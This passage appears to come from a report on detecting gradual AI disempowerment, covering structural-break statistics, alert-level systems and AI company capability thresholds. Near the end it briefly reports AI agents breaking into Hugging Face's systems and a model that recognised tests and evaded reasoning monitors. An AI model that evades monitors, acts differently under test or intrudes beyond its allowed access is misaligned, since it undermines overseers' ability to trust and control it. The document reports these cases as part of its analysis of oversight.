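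A minimum can also shift. Gao and colleagues warn that decision-makers who expect little public support may choose modest measures over bold ones. They cite a proposal to counter this by setting ambitious goals and planning backwards from them. A legislature that reviewed its minimum every five years might lower it each time to match what people had got used to. It could make this harder by requiring a public vote on any reduction and publishing the original figures beside the new ones. Legislators would then use the fixed past date to track what had changed and the minimum to decide when to act.

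### What can still be recorded

Both the record and the minimum will be better if analysts know what people could do before AI spread. Some evidence of this survives, including software projects' review records, court judgments, the 2022 PISA scores and some clinics' colonoscopy results from before they adopted AI. Researchers could also still mark old exam papers or count how many people signed off a decision in 2019. They should copy such records soon, because organisations delete old files and replace the software that can read them.

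Where no records exist, people's memories may fill some of the gap. Daniel Pauly complained in a conversation published by Oceana (2017) that many fisheries scientists dismiss information about the past as anecdotal. *An approach to assess data-less small-scale fisheries* describes how five people spent a month interviewing fishers on rivers in the Congo basin and collected thousands of observations covering half a century. But fishers may overstate or understate old catches to qualify for subsidies or to fit a story their community tells.

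Fisheries researchers have found ways to reduce such errors. In *Matching Fishers' Knowledge and Landing Data to Overcome Data Missing*, they asked about 2003, then 1993 and then 2013, to make fishers less likely to describe a steady decline out of habit. In *What can be learned from fishers' perceptions for fishery management planning?*, researchers in Madagascar used a severe cyclone in 2009 to help people place their memories, and asked about great catches because people remember those better than typical ones. An interviewer could likewise ask translators about their hardest job during the first months of the pandemic, instead of how they usually worked "before AI". Even so, a researcher quoted in Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009) warned that time can warp memories and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring.

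Other evidence can no longer be collected. If an office adopted AI without first testing its staff, nobody can measure how well they worked before. Testing them today couldn't separate lost skill from everything else that has changed. Researchers could test people who still work without AI, but those people may differ from the ones who adopted it early. It is also too late to ask managers in 2021 how carefully they read the advice they approved.

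Measurements are therefore most urgent in places that are about to adopt AI. A tax office that plans to introduce it next year could give staff a set of old returns to process now, record their speed and accuracy, and keep similar returns for later tests.

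## How soon a break in a slow social series can be detected

A structural break is a lasting change in the level, trend or spread of a data series. Even with a good baseline, an analyst needs time to tell a break from an ordinary run of high or low readings. Breaks are much easier to find in a finished record than as they happen, because later data show whether the change lasted.

In the mid-1990s, for example, US output per hour began to grow faster as companies adopted computers and the internet. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) describes a model that estimates the probability that the economy is in a period of high productivity growth. With data up to 2025, the model clearly places the mid-1990s in such a period. With data only up to 1997, the probability was rising, but the result was far from certain. Both estimates used revised figures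 that economists did not have at the time, so they would have been even less sure.

### Finding a break in a finished record

The economist Gregory Chow published a test in 1960 for a break at a date the analyst already suspects. The analyst fits one trend line to the whole series, then separate lines to the data before and after that date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce:

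**F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)]**

S is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the separate lines. n is the number of observations, and k is 2 because each line has a level and a slope. If a series has 40 quarterly values, S is 100, and S₁ and S₂ add up to 80, then F is 4.5. Without a break, F would exceed about 3.3 only 5% of the time, so the analyst would conclude that the series has a break.

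That conclusion holds only if the date was chosen without looking at the data. Someone who looks at a graph and picks the quarter where the line seems to bend has in effect tried dozens of dates and kept the best. A fairer test is to calculate F for every date except those near the ends and compare the largest value with a stricter cutoff, here about 5.9, so an F of 4.5 would not be enough.

*The Digital-Energy Recomposition of the Kitchin Cycle* (2026) first assumed that an AI era began in early 2021, then searched for breaks without that assumption. GDP's correlation with US investment in information technology changed in mid-2014, and its correlation with semiconductor production changed in mid-2020, during the pandemic. For the electricity use of Irish data centres, the most likely date for a break was early 2021, as assumed, but with only 39 observations the evidence was too weak to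 rule out no change.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method for series that may have several breaks. For each possible number of breaks, it finds the dates that minimize the total squared error within the segments. Adding breaks always improves the fit, so one common approach adds a penalty for each break. The analyst also sets a minimum segment length so that one unusual month cannot count as a separate segment.

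*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) applied a method of this kind to monthly US unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to 2025. It divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could affect. All five groups had breaks in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022. The three most exposed groups had another between April and June 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The risk of unemployment levelled off or fell after this last break, so the break does not look like a sign of job losses from AI.

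The exact dates are also doubtful. Frank and colleagues set a minimum segment length of 12 months, and most of these breaks, including the one in April 2023 for the two most exposed groups, are exactly 12 months from another break. Their method gives each segment a single level, so it represents a slope as a series of steps. The minimum length may therefore have determined some of the dates.

### Noticing a break as it happens

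The statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954 as a way to inspect a continuous process. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the normal level and standard deviation of the series from a stable period.
2. Express each new reading, z, as the number of standard deviations it is above the normal level.
3. Add z to a running total and subtract an allowance, commonly 0.5. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
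4. Raise an alarm when the total passes a limit, commonly 5.

**new total = max(0, old total + z − 0.5)**

A two-sided chart keeps a second total for falls, which uses −z instead of z. Here is the upper total for eight invented readings:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Total | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 5.3 |

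No reading is more than two standard deviations above normal, so an inspector who judged them one at a time might see nothing wrong. The total passes the limit at the eighth reading because too many of the readings are high. The total was last at zero after the first reading, which suggests that the change began with the second.

The allowance determines which shifts the chart detects best. The lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026) recommend setting it to half the size of the shift the analyst most wants to catch, so an allowance of 0.5 standard deviations suits a shift of one standard deviation. A smaller allowance is better for small shifts but slower to detect large ones.

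*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that estimates a probability for each possible date of the last break, instead of raising an alarm. After each reading, the method updates these probabilities according to how well the data since each date would have predicted that reading. It also allows for a new break, with a probability that the analyst sets in advance.

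In a simplified example, suppose the analyst expects a break once in 40 quarters on average, a 2.5% chance each quarter, and then sees a reading that is four times as likely after a break as before one. The probability that a break has occurred rises to about 9%. A second such reading in the next quarter raises it to 34%, and a third raises it to 69%. A government could compare these probabilities directly with the cost of acting. But they depend on the 2.5%, which would be a guess for human influence, and the method assumes that changes are abrupt.

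### The delay in numbers

The statistics software company JMP publishes a table of the average number of readings a CUSUM chart takes to raise an alarm. With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, the average is 465 readings when nothing has changed. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the same number. The table below converts JMP's figures into time.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Readings before an alarm | Quarterly data | Monthly data |
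|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 116 years | 39 years |
| 0.25 | 139 | 35 years | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 38 | 9.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 1 | 10.4 | 2.6 years | 10 months |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1 year | 4 months |

The monthly column understates detection times if monthly figures are noisier than quarterly ones. Suppose each quarterly figure is the average of three monthly figures with unrelated errors. A shift of one standard deviation in the quarterly data is then a shift of 0.58 standard deviations in the monthly data. The chart needs about 28 months to detect it with monthly data, compared with 31 months with quarterly data, and monthly data also produce three times as many false alarms. Monthly data would help much more if more people also answered the survey.

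The invented example at the start included 18 months for detection, so a detection time of 31 months is too long. With five years until the point of no return, the response would come seven months too late. If the government had agreed on the response in advance, the response would come five months before that point. For a shift of half a standard deviation, detection alone would take almost ten years.

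The usual limit is probably too strict, because a government worried about a permanent loss can tolerate more than one false alarm in 116 years. By a standard approximation, lowering the limit from 5 to 3 would give a false alarm about every 15 years and cut the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation to 19 months. A shift of half a standard deviation would still take more than four years to detect.

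All these figures assume that the analyst knows the normal level. An estimate from four years of quarterly data is typically off by a quarter of a standard deviation. That error has the same effect on the chart as a real shift, so it could cut the average time to a false alarm from 116 years to 35. The normal level is harder to estimate for delegation to AI, because the use of AI has hardly had a stable period to measure.

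### Drift, correlated readings and many indicators

Gradual change is harder to detect than a jump of the same final size. Suppose an indicator rises by 0.05 standard deviations a quarter. For the first ten quarters the rise is no larger than the allowance, so on average it adds nothing to the chart's total. Without random variation, the total would pass 5 after 24 quarters, or six years, when the indicator had moved 1.2 standard deviations. An analyst who kept updating the normal level might never get an alarm, because the normal level would rise along with the indicator.

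A smaller allowance would help, but it would cause more false alarms or require a higher limit. The chart still could not date the start of a drift precisely, because the first few readings after the drift begins look almost the same as those before it.

Correlated readings make a CUSUM chart give more false alarms. The chart is designed for readings whose random errors are unrelated, but a high unemployment figure is usually followed by another. If the autocorrelation is 0.5, random errors build up in the running total about 1.7 times as far as they would if they were unrelated. A rough calculation suggests a false alarm every 20 to 40 readings instead of every 465. On quarterly data, that is at least one false alarm a decade.

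One remedy is to forecast each reading from the one before and use the chart on the forecast errors, which are unrelated to each other if the forecast is good. But the forecast soon adjusts to a new level, which hides part of the shift. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, a shift of one standard deviation would take about seven years to detect in quarterly data. This problem would grow in a system nearing a tipping point, because the system would recover more slowly from disturbances, which raises autocorrelation.

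Watching more indicators also produces more false alarms. One chart with the usual settings has about an 8% chance of a false alarm within ten years of quarterly data. With 20 unrelated indicators, the chance of at least one false alarm is 82%. Raising the alarm limit from 5 to about 8 would bring the whole set back to one false alarm in 116 years, but the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation would grow from 2.6 years to about four. Indicators that share errors could also set off several alarms in one year, which officials might mistake for independent evidence.

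### When the question changes

The largest break in the official US figures on companies' use of AI came from a change in the wording of a survey question. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey used to ask whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", which excluded, for example, a bakery that used AI only to write its advertisements. According to the research organisation EIG, the share of firms answering yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025.

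In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking firms about AI use "in any business function". The Federal Reserve (2026) put the share of firms using AI at about 18% at the end of the year. The share had risen by only 3.9 percentage points in the year before the change, so the new wording added roughly two years' growth at once, a break that any test would detect. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share then stayed between 17% and 20% until May 2026.

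An analyst who joined the two series would also misdate the acceleration. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg used only answers to the old question, which kept the figures comparable, and found that adoption growth rose around August 2024 from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year. Poleg chose the date from the data and calls the result exploratory.

Multiplying the old figures by 1.8 would remove the jump, but the old and new figures might still not be comparable, because firms may take up AI for advertising at a different pace than for production. The Bureau could have asked a random half of firms each question for a few months to see how the answers differed. Without such an overlap, it is safer to treat the new figures as a new series and wait for a new normal level to emerge.

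Weighting affects survey results as much as question wording does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but these firms accounted for 32% of employment. Switching from the share of firms to the share of employment would make AI use appear to jump by 14 percentage points, even if no firm had changed its behavior.

Incomplete records can produce a false break too. Frank and colleagues found that 2023 and 2024 graduates who took jobs exposed to AI seemed to have searched for longer than their classmates, a reversal of the earlier pattern. But they could follow older graduates for up to three years and the newest for only a few months. When they counted only jobs that began within a year of graduation, the reversal disappeared.

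The survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, which might give more lead time than any improvement in break tests. At the start of 2025 about 9% expected to, and the Federal Reserve notes that actual use was in line with that forecast by the end of June. Forecasts under the new wording look slightly high so far. More than 20% of firms expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, but actual use up to May did not exceed 20%.

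### Labour's share of income

A break can be hard to date even in a long series. Official US figures for labour's share of income, the first indicator that Kulveit and colleagues propose, go back to the 1940s. Yet economists have argued for more than a decade about when the share began to fall, by how much and why.

Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman dated a worldwide decline in labor's share of income to the early 1980s and attributed about half of it to cheaper capital goods, such as computers. The main official US series fell most steeply after 2000, which fits better with explanations such as competition from imports. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin pointed to offshoring, but also concluded that about a third of the published US decline came from how statisticians estimate the wages of the self-employed. These wages have to be estimated because the income of, say, a café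 owner is partly pay for work and partly profit, and nobody records the split.

Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng attributed the whole decline in labour's share of US income to a change in accounting. Statisticians used to treat software and research as running costs, but now count them as investment. Suppose wages are 60 and GDP is 100, so labour's share is 60%. If statisticians reclassify software spending of 5 as investment, GDP becomes 105 and labour's share falls to 57%, though no worker's pay has changed. The new accounts may still be more accurate, since the software does belong to the company's owners.

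Gene Grossman and Ezra Oberfield reviewed this research in 2022 and found that the proposed explanations would together account for the decline in labour's share of income many times over. A government that set a trigger level for labour's share would therefore need to specify the series, the treatment of the self-employed and the accounting rules, and to keep calculating the old version of the series after each revision.

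### Has AI already caused a break?

Many studies of AI and employment compare the periods before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. That date comes from outside the data, as the Chow test requires, but several other things changed at about the same time.

Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk in the occupations most exposed to AI began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates that March. In one of the paper's statistical models, exposed occupations appeared to do much worse after the release, but that effect disappeared when the model allowed interest rates to affect exposed and unexposed occupations differently.

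This is good evidence against using ChatGPT's release date to measure AI's effect, but weaker evidence that AI had no effect. Interest rates were above 3% in only two months before the release, so the data can barely separate the effect of interest rates from that of AI, as the paper acknowledges. Unemployment claims also leave out graduates who never found a first job, the group in which an early effect seems most likely. Frank and colleagues examined that group separately, using online career profiles, and found that graduates of 2021 and 2022 were entering AI-exposed jobs at unusually low rates even before the release.

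Job advertisements give a similar date. An analysis published by EIG (2026) found that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (New York Fed, Liberty Street Economics, 2026) tested whether advertisements for exposed occupations fell disproportionately after ChatGPT's release and found little sign of a separate decline due to AI.

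A placebo test is a useful check on any proposed break date. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), which models how the public responds to AI innovation, tested every month of 2022 as a possible break, including the eight months without an AI milestone as well as the four with one. The month of ChatGPT's release ranked 11th out of 12, and February, which had no milestone, ranked first.

The gap in young people's employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report is harder to dismiss, because it has been growing and does not depend on a sharp break in November 2022. However, their headline figures exaggerate that growth. Successive versions of the paper gave 13%, 16% and 19%, but the first two came from a regression and the third from the simpler comparison described earlier, which already gave 15% for July 2025.

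Such data can be slow to provide a warning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had monthly data but first reported the gap in August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release. More than a year later, economists still disagree about the cause. In the hypothetical example with five years left, almost four would have passed before officials knew which problem they had.

Productivity data are no clearer. The San Francisco Fed's model estimates a 57% probability that the US has entered a period of high growth if it uses output per hour, but only 21% if it uses a measure that also accounts for equipment and other resources. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) expresses more confidence that a revival has begun and estimates trend growth at 2.5% a year.

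Even if growth has picked up, AI may not be the reason. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a Kansas City Fed study, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found that productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI, but that this explained little of the overall improvement. They also chose the periods in advance, starting the AI period in the third quarter of 2022, so the study cannot confirm when the change began.

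Frank and colleagues think separating AI from other causes will require records that link workers to their employers' actual use of AI. If companies recorded when they handed over each kind of work to AI, researchers would have thousands of known dates instead of one. They could then much more easily distinguish the effects of AI from those of an interest rate rise that affected every company in the same month. Companies that adopt early may still differ from the rest, and some may stop hiring before they adopt, so a random order of adoption would be better. A tax authority could randomize the order in which its own offices adopt AI.

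## Whether alert levels lead to action

Many organisations use alert levels, such as colours or numbered phases on a published scale of danger, to get people to respond to warnings. A minister who doesn't read technical reports can still see at once that the level has gone from yellow to orange.

To understand why some scales lead to action and others don't, it helps to ask what changes the level, who decides to change it, what response is tied to it, and what happened when it changed.

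### The pandemic phases of 2009

When a new flu virus, H1N1, appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) had a six-phase scale based on how far a virus had spread. Phase 5 meant that the virus was passing between people in two countries in one WHO region. Phase 6, the official start of a pandemic, meant that it was also established in a second region. WHO's Director-General chose the phase on the advice of an Emergency Committee of experts.

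WHO raised the level from Phase 3 to Phase 4 on 27 April, to Phase 5 on 29 April and to Phase 6 on 11 June. An expert committee later reviewed these decisions in WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011). Two of the increases triggered measures arranged in advance. Immediately after declaring Phase 5, WHO began sending three million courses of an antiviral drug to Mexico and 71 preselected low-income countries, and delivered them within a month. Phase 6 activated some advance vaccine contracts.

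Nobody could stockpile the vaccine itself, because manufacturers needed the new virus to make it, and the first doses took months. WHO sent 78 million doses to 77 countries, after delays over legal liability, national approval rules and transport. The review committee thought advance agreements could have avoided some of these delays. It also found that the scale had "more stages than differentiated responses" and suggested cutting it to three stages: baseline, alert and pandemic.

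WHO could not make governments follow its advice. It recommended against restricting trade, and there was no evidence that pork was dangerous, but several countries banned pork from North America and one ordered the slaughter of all its pigs.

The fiercest dispute was over severity. The scale measured only spread, and the vast majority of patients did not need hospital care, so many people thought the highest alert was a mistake. WHO had also removed, without explanation, a statement on one of its web pages that pandemics cause "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". Critics suspected that it had changed the definition to enrich vaccine makers. The review committee found no evidence of this, and said WHO had delayed Phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions. But WHO had fed the suspicion by keeping the names of its Emergency Committee secret until the pandemic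 was over.

During the 2009 flu pandemic, officials had to order vaccine before they knew how dangerous the virus was. In an early Mexican study, 58 of 899 hospital patients became critically ill, and 41% of those died. Advisers to the US president described a scenario with 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, and the midpoint was five times the actual toll. A World Health Organization review committee later recommended measuring severity in every flu epidemic, so that officials would have practice before the next pandemic.

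A scale for delegation to AI could go wrong in the same way if its level rose with the share of companies using AI. It could reach the top while people still made every important decision, or stay low while a few ministries handed their important decisions to AI.

### The emergency declaration of 2020

WHO has a separate alarm under the International Health Regulations, called a public health emergency of international concern. In 2020 it had no intermediate levels, so WHO could only declare an emergency or not. The Emergency Committee first met about the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January and could not agree on whether it was an emergency. WHO declared one on 30 January, when there were fewer than 100 confirmed cases outside China.

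WHO raised its formal alarm about COVID-19 almost six weeks before it began calling the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March 2020. Many countries took strong measures only after WHO used that word, although it had no legal force under the International Health Regulations. An independent panel later called February 2020 a lost month because most countries had waited to see what would happen.

Governments have since added an alert level, the "pandemic emergency", which WHO has been able to declare since September 2025. MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) describes it as the new highest alert. Its conditions include a threat to the capacity of health systems, so it covers harm as well as spread. But the amendments that created it give WHO no new powers, as South Centre (2025) points out, and the main challenge is for countries to build the capacity to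 act. Because the new level sits above the one WHO declared in January 2020, it does not make warnings come any earlier.

### Famine warnings

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a five-phase scale of hunger. An area is in Phase 5, famine, when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children have acute malnutrition, and at least 2 people in 10,000 die each day. In a district of 500,000 people, that death rate means 100 deaths a day, or about 3,000 a month.

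A famine declaration is therefore a lagging indicator of hunger, and anyone hoping to prevent deaths has to act on forecasts. The forecasts before Somalia's 2011 famine were good. The Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011) reports that the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government funds, predicted poor rains as early as August 2010. FEWS NET issued a specific famine warning in March 2011, and the United Nations declared famine in July. FEWS NET (2012) describes surveys that found malnutrition above the famine threshold in 11 of 16 places and death rates above the threshold in five areas. IPS's *Another Somalian Famine* (2017) puts the death toll at about 258,000, half of them children under five. UN officials have said about half the victims died before the declaration.

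*Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012) found that the humanitarian system "remained dormant" through the 11 months of warnings, when early help could have protected people's livelihoods. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) blamed a lack of incentives to act early and predicted that preventable food emergencies would continue however good the warnings were. An aid minister who pays to prevent a famine may have to defend the expense if none follows, while one who waits for a declaration is doing what many others do.

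ENN's *The 2011 famine in Somalia* cites obstacles besides money, including conflict, rising food prices and US anti-terrorism laws that kept aid out of the south. When another famine threatened Somalia in 2017, donors gave more money earlier, aid workers could reach more of the country, and no famine followed. The IPC scale was much the same in both years, so better warning levels cannot explain the difference.

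Experts have since found famine in South Sudan in 2017, in Sudan's Darfur region in 2024 and in Gaza in August 2025. War and restrictions on aid were major causes in all three, and an earlier alert alone would not have let food through. Sudan's government also disputed the finding of famine there and suspended its participation in the IPC in December 2024, and Israel rejected the finding about Gaza.

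A warning system can also lose its independence or its funding. In December 2024, FEWS NET withdrew a warning of famine in northern Gaza after the US ambassador to Israel criticised its population figures. The following month the US government froze foreign aid, and FEWS NET went offline for several months. The IPC continued without one of its main sources of analysis. A body that monitored delegation to AI would face similar risks if it depended on AI companies for money or data.

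### Why the US dropped its terror colours

The United States introduced a colour-coded terrorism alert in March 2002, with five levels from green to red. In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, Schneier compares it with DEFCON, a five-level military scale under which each change requires units to take specific actions. The colours required nothing specific of the public, who were given only advice, such as buying plastic sheeting and duct tape.

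The US government changed its colour-coded terrorism threat level 17 times between 2002 and 2006 but never used the bottom two colours, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Panel to Homeland Security*. As of September 2009, the level had last changed in 2006, after the discovery of a plot to blow up flights from Britain (Associated Press, 2009). Tom Ridge, the former Secretary of Homeland Security, wrote in his memoir that he had come under pressure to raise the level just before the 2004 presidential election.

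A task force examined the system in 2009. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records that the system had worked reasonably well for police and other emergency services, who had learned what to expect at each level, but poorly for the public. The task force's findings, which Security Debrief reproduces, describe public feeling as indifference at best and a disturbing lack of confidence at worst.

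The task force thought a central flaw was that the alert level rose more easily than it fell. This is understandable, because officials can defend a high alert as caution but will be blamed if they lower it shortly before an attack. The task force suggested that any raised alert should end automatically within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. It also wanted officials to name the region or industry in danger, tell people what to do, and later explain what had happened to the threat.

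In April 2011 the government replaced the colours with a system that would issue an alert only for a specific or credible threat (White House, 2011). The new system had two levels, "elevated" and "imminent" (City of Miramar, *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System*). But Grossman (2015) found that it had issued no alerts since it began. Perhaps no threat had met the standard, or perhaps officials found the standard too strict to use. In December 2015 the department added a less specific kind of notice, called a bulletin.

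### Scales that require no response

The Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published since 1947, shows how close the Bulletin's experts think humanity is to destroying itself. They set it at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991 and 89 seconds to midnight in 2025. The clock attracts attention whenever it moves, but no government has promised to act at any particular setting, and nobody can check whether a setting was right.

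Planetary boundaries have a firmer basis in measurement. They are limits for nine features of the Earth, such as the climate and fresh water, beyond which the risk of serious environmental change rises. By 2025, scientists judged that people had crossed seven of them, but crossing one does not oblige anyone to act either. People have not crossed the ozone boundary, largely because a 1987 treaty set dates for cutting the use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Researchers proposed the boundaries more than 20 years later, so the boundaries did not prompt the treaty.

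A scale's top level can also cover too wide a range of severity. The US coral bleaching scale used to stop at Alert Level 2, which began at 8 degree-weeks of heat stress, so a reef manager could not tell from the alert level whether a reef faced serious losses or near-total death. After the extreme heat of 2023, the people who run the scale added three levels, the highest beginning at 20 degree-weeks, where most corals on a reef are likely to die.

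### Capability thresholds at AI companies

Several AI companies have set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company says it will apply stronger safeguards. These are the closest thing to preset trigger levels for AI, but they measure what an AI system can do, which bears only indirectly on how much influence people keep.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge therefore no longer applies when competition is close, which is when a company has the most reason to skimp on safeguards.

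OpenAI's rules had a harder test that year. Its Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that a model can reach Critical either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal. The rules then require safeguards during development and call for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

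On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. It slowed the model's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, named Astra the company's first model at that level. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, with limits on access to the strongest cyber tools.

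One reading is that competition weakened the thresholds. OpenAI released the model 27 days after its first warning. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the rules were changing while it applied them. The Critical level had stopped some work in August, but in October OpenAI released another Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, and charged developers half the price of the previous Terra. OpenAI's own example of work for Terra was copying details from invoices into accounting software.

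The Critical level has also started to cover very different degrees of danger, as the old coral scale did. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to exploit recently published flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. GPT-6 Astra ran code of its choice in 31.5% of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, did so in 53.5%. Both models are rated Critical. In another test, no model could break into a fully protected target, so the danger could grow much further without a change of level.

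The other interpretation is that the thresholds changed how OpenAI behaved. The framework did not forbid the release of a Critical model with adequate safeguards, but the safeguards had real drawbacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. Infobae also reports that OpenAI tightened its limits for GPT-6.2 so much that the models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

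The evidence fits a modest version of the second reading. Reaching Critical affected how OpenAI developed and released its models, but it did not keep Critical models off the market for long. It is also hard to know how much of the change the threshold caused. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) bases the case for stronger safeguards on both the Critical evidence and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI probably held back GPT-6.1 Astra more because of other safety standards than because of its cyber level, since it released Terra at the same level.

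OpenAI also judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. An internal advisory group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi doubts that the safeguards would be enough if it mattered most. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the measurements used to set the level become less reliable as models improve.

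GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first public model to reach the High level for self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems. This is the threshold most relevant to gradual disempowerment. In response, OpenAI checked the model's behaviour, isolated its research systems more strictly and built a central system, Control Room, that can stop a model's tasks. But the threshold does not measure how much of the research people still direct, so a laboratory could hand over most of its decisions to a weaker model without crossing it.

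### What goes with action

| System | What moves the level | Who decides | Response bound to it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic phases, 2009 | Spread of a virus | WHO's Director-General, with expert advice | Antiviral stockpile and some vaccine contracts | Fast delivery of antivirals, slow delivery of vaccine |
| Health emergency, 2020 | An international health risk | WHO's Director-General, with expert advice | Recommendations only | Most countries waited |
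| Famine scale, Somalia 2011 | Hunger, malnutrition and deaths | Technical analysts, then the UN | None | Help came too late for many |
| US terror colours | Officials' view of the threat | US government | Emergency services' own plans | Emergency services used it, the public lost confidence |
| OpenAI's Critical cyber level | Tests and expert judgement | OpenAI | Stronger safeguards, or a halt until it specifies them | Some work paused, then a release with limits |

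Alerts most clearly lead to action when the response is already funded. In 2009, stockpiled antivirals reached 72 countries within a month, while negotiations held up vaccine donations. The review committee recommended a fund of at least $100 million that WHO could draw on during an emergency. Some aid programmes now release money earlier, when a disaster is forecast. In July 2020, a flood forecast in Bangladesh triggered a UN payment agreed in advance, and families received cash before the water peaked.

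Narrow triggers help because particular people know what to do when one is met. An airport can add guards after an alert about flights from one country, but a farmer in Kansas could do nothing useful in response to an orange alert for the whole United States. Narrowness is not enough, though. The famine thresholds are among the most precise of any scale, but they are reached too late to trigger prevention.

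The case for an independent decision-maker rests mostly on problems that arose without one. Ridge came under political pressure, FEWS NET withdrew a warning after its funder's ambassador objected, and OpenAI rules on products it wants to sell. The decision-maker's independence also has to be visible, since WHO's secret committee drew suspicion. But the analysts in Somalia gave a clear warning and had no power to release aid, so independence works best when the decision also releases funds.

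Frequent use can show people whether a scale is reliable. Coral managers can find out within weeks whether an alert was right. The terror colours also changed often at first, but the public rarely learned whether a threat had been real, so they had little basis for judging the scale. The tax office's yearly test could show managers how far to trust its results before one triggered expensive retraining.
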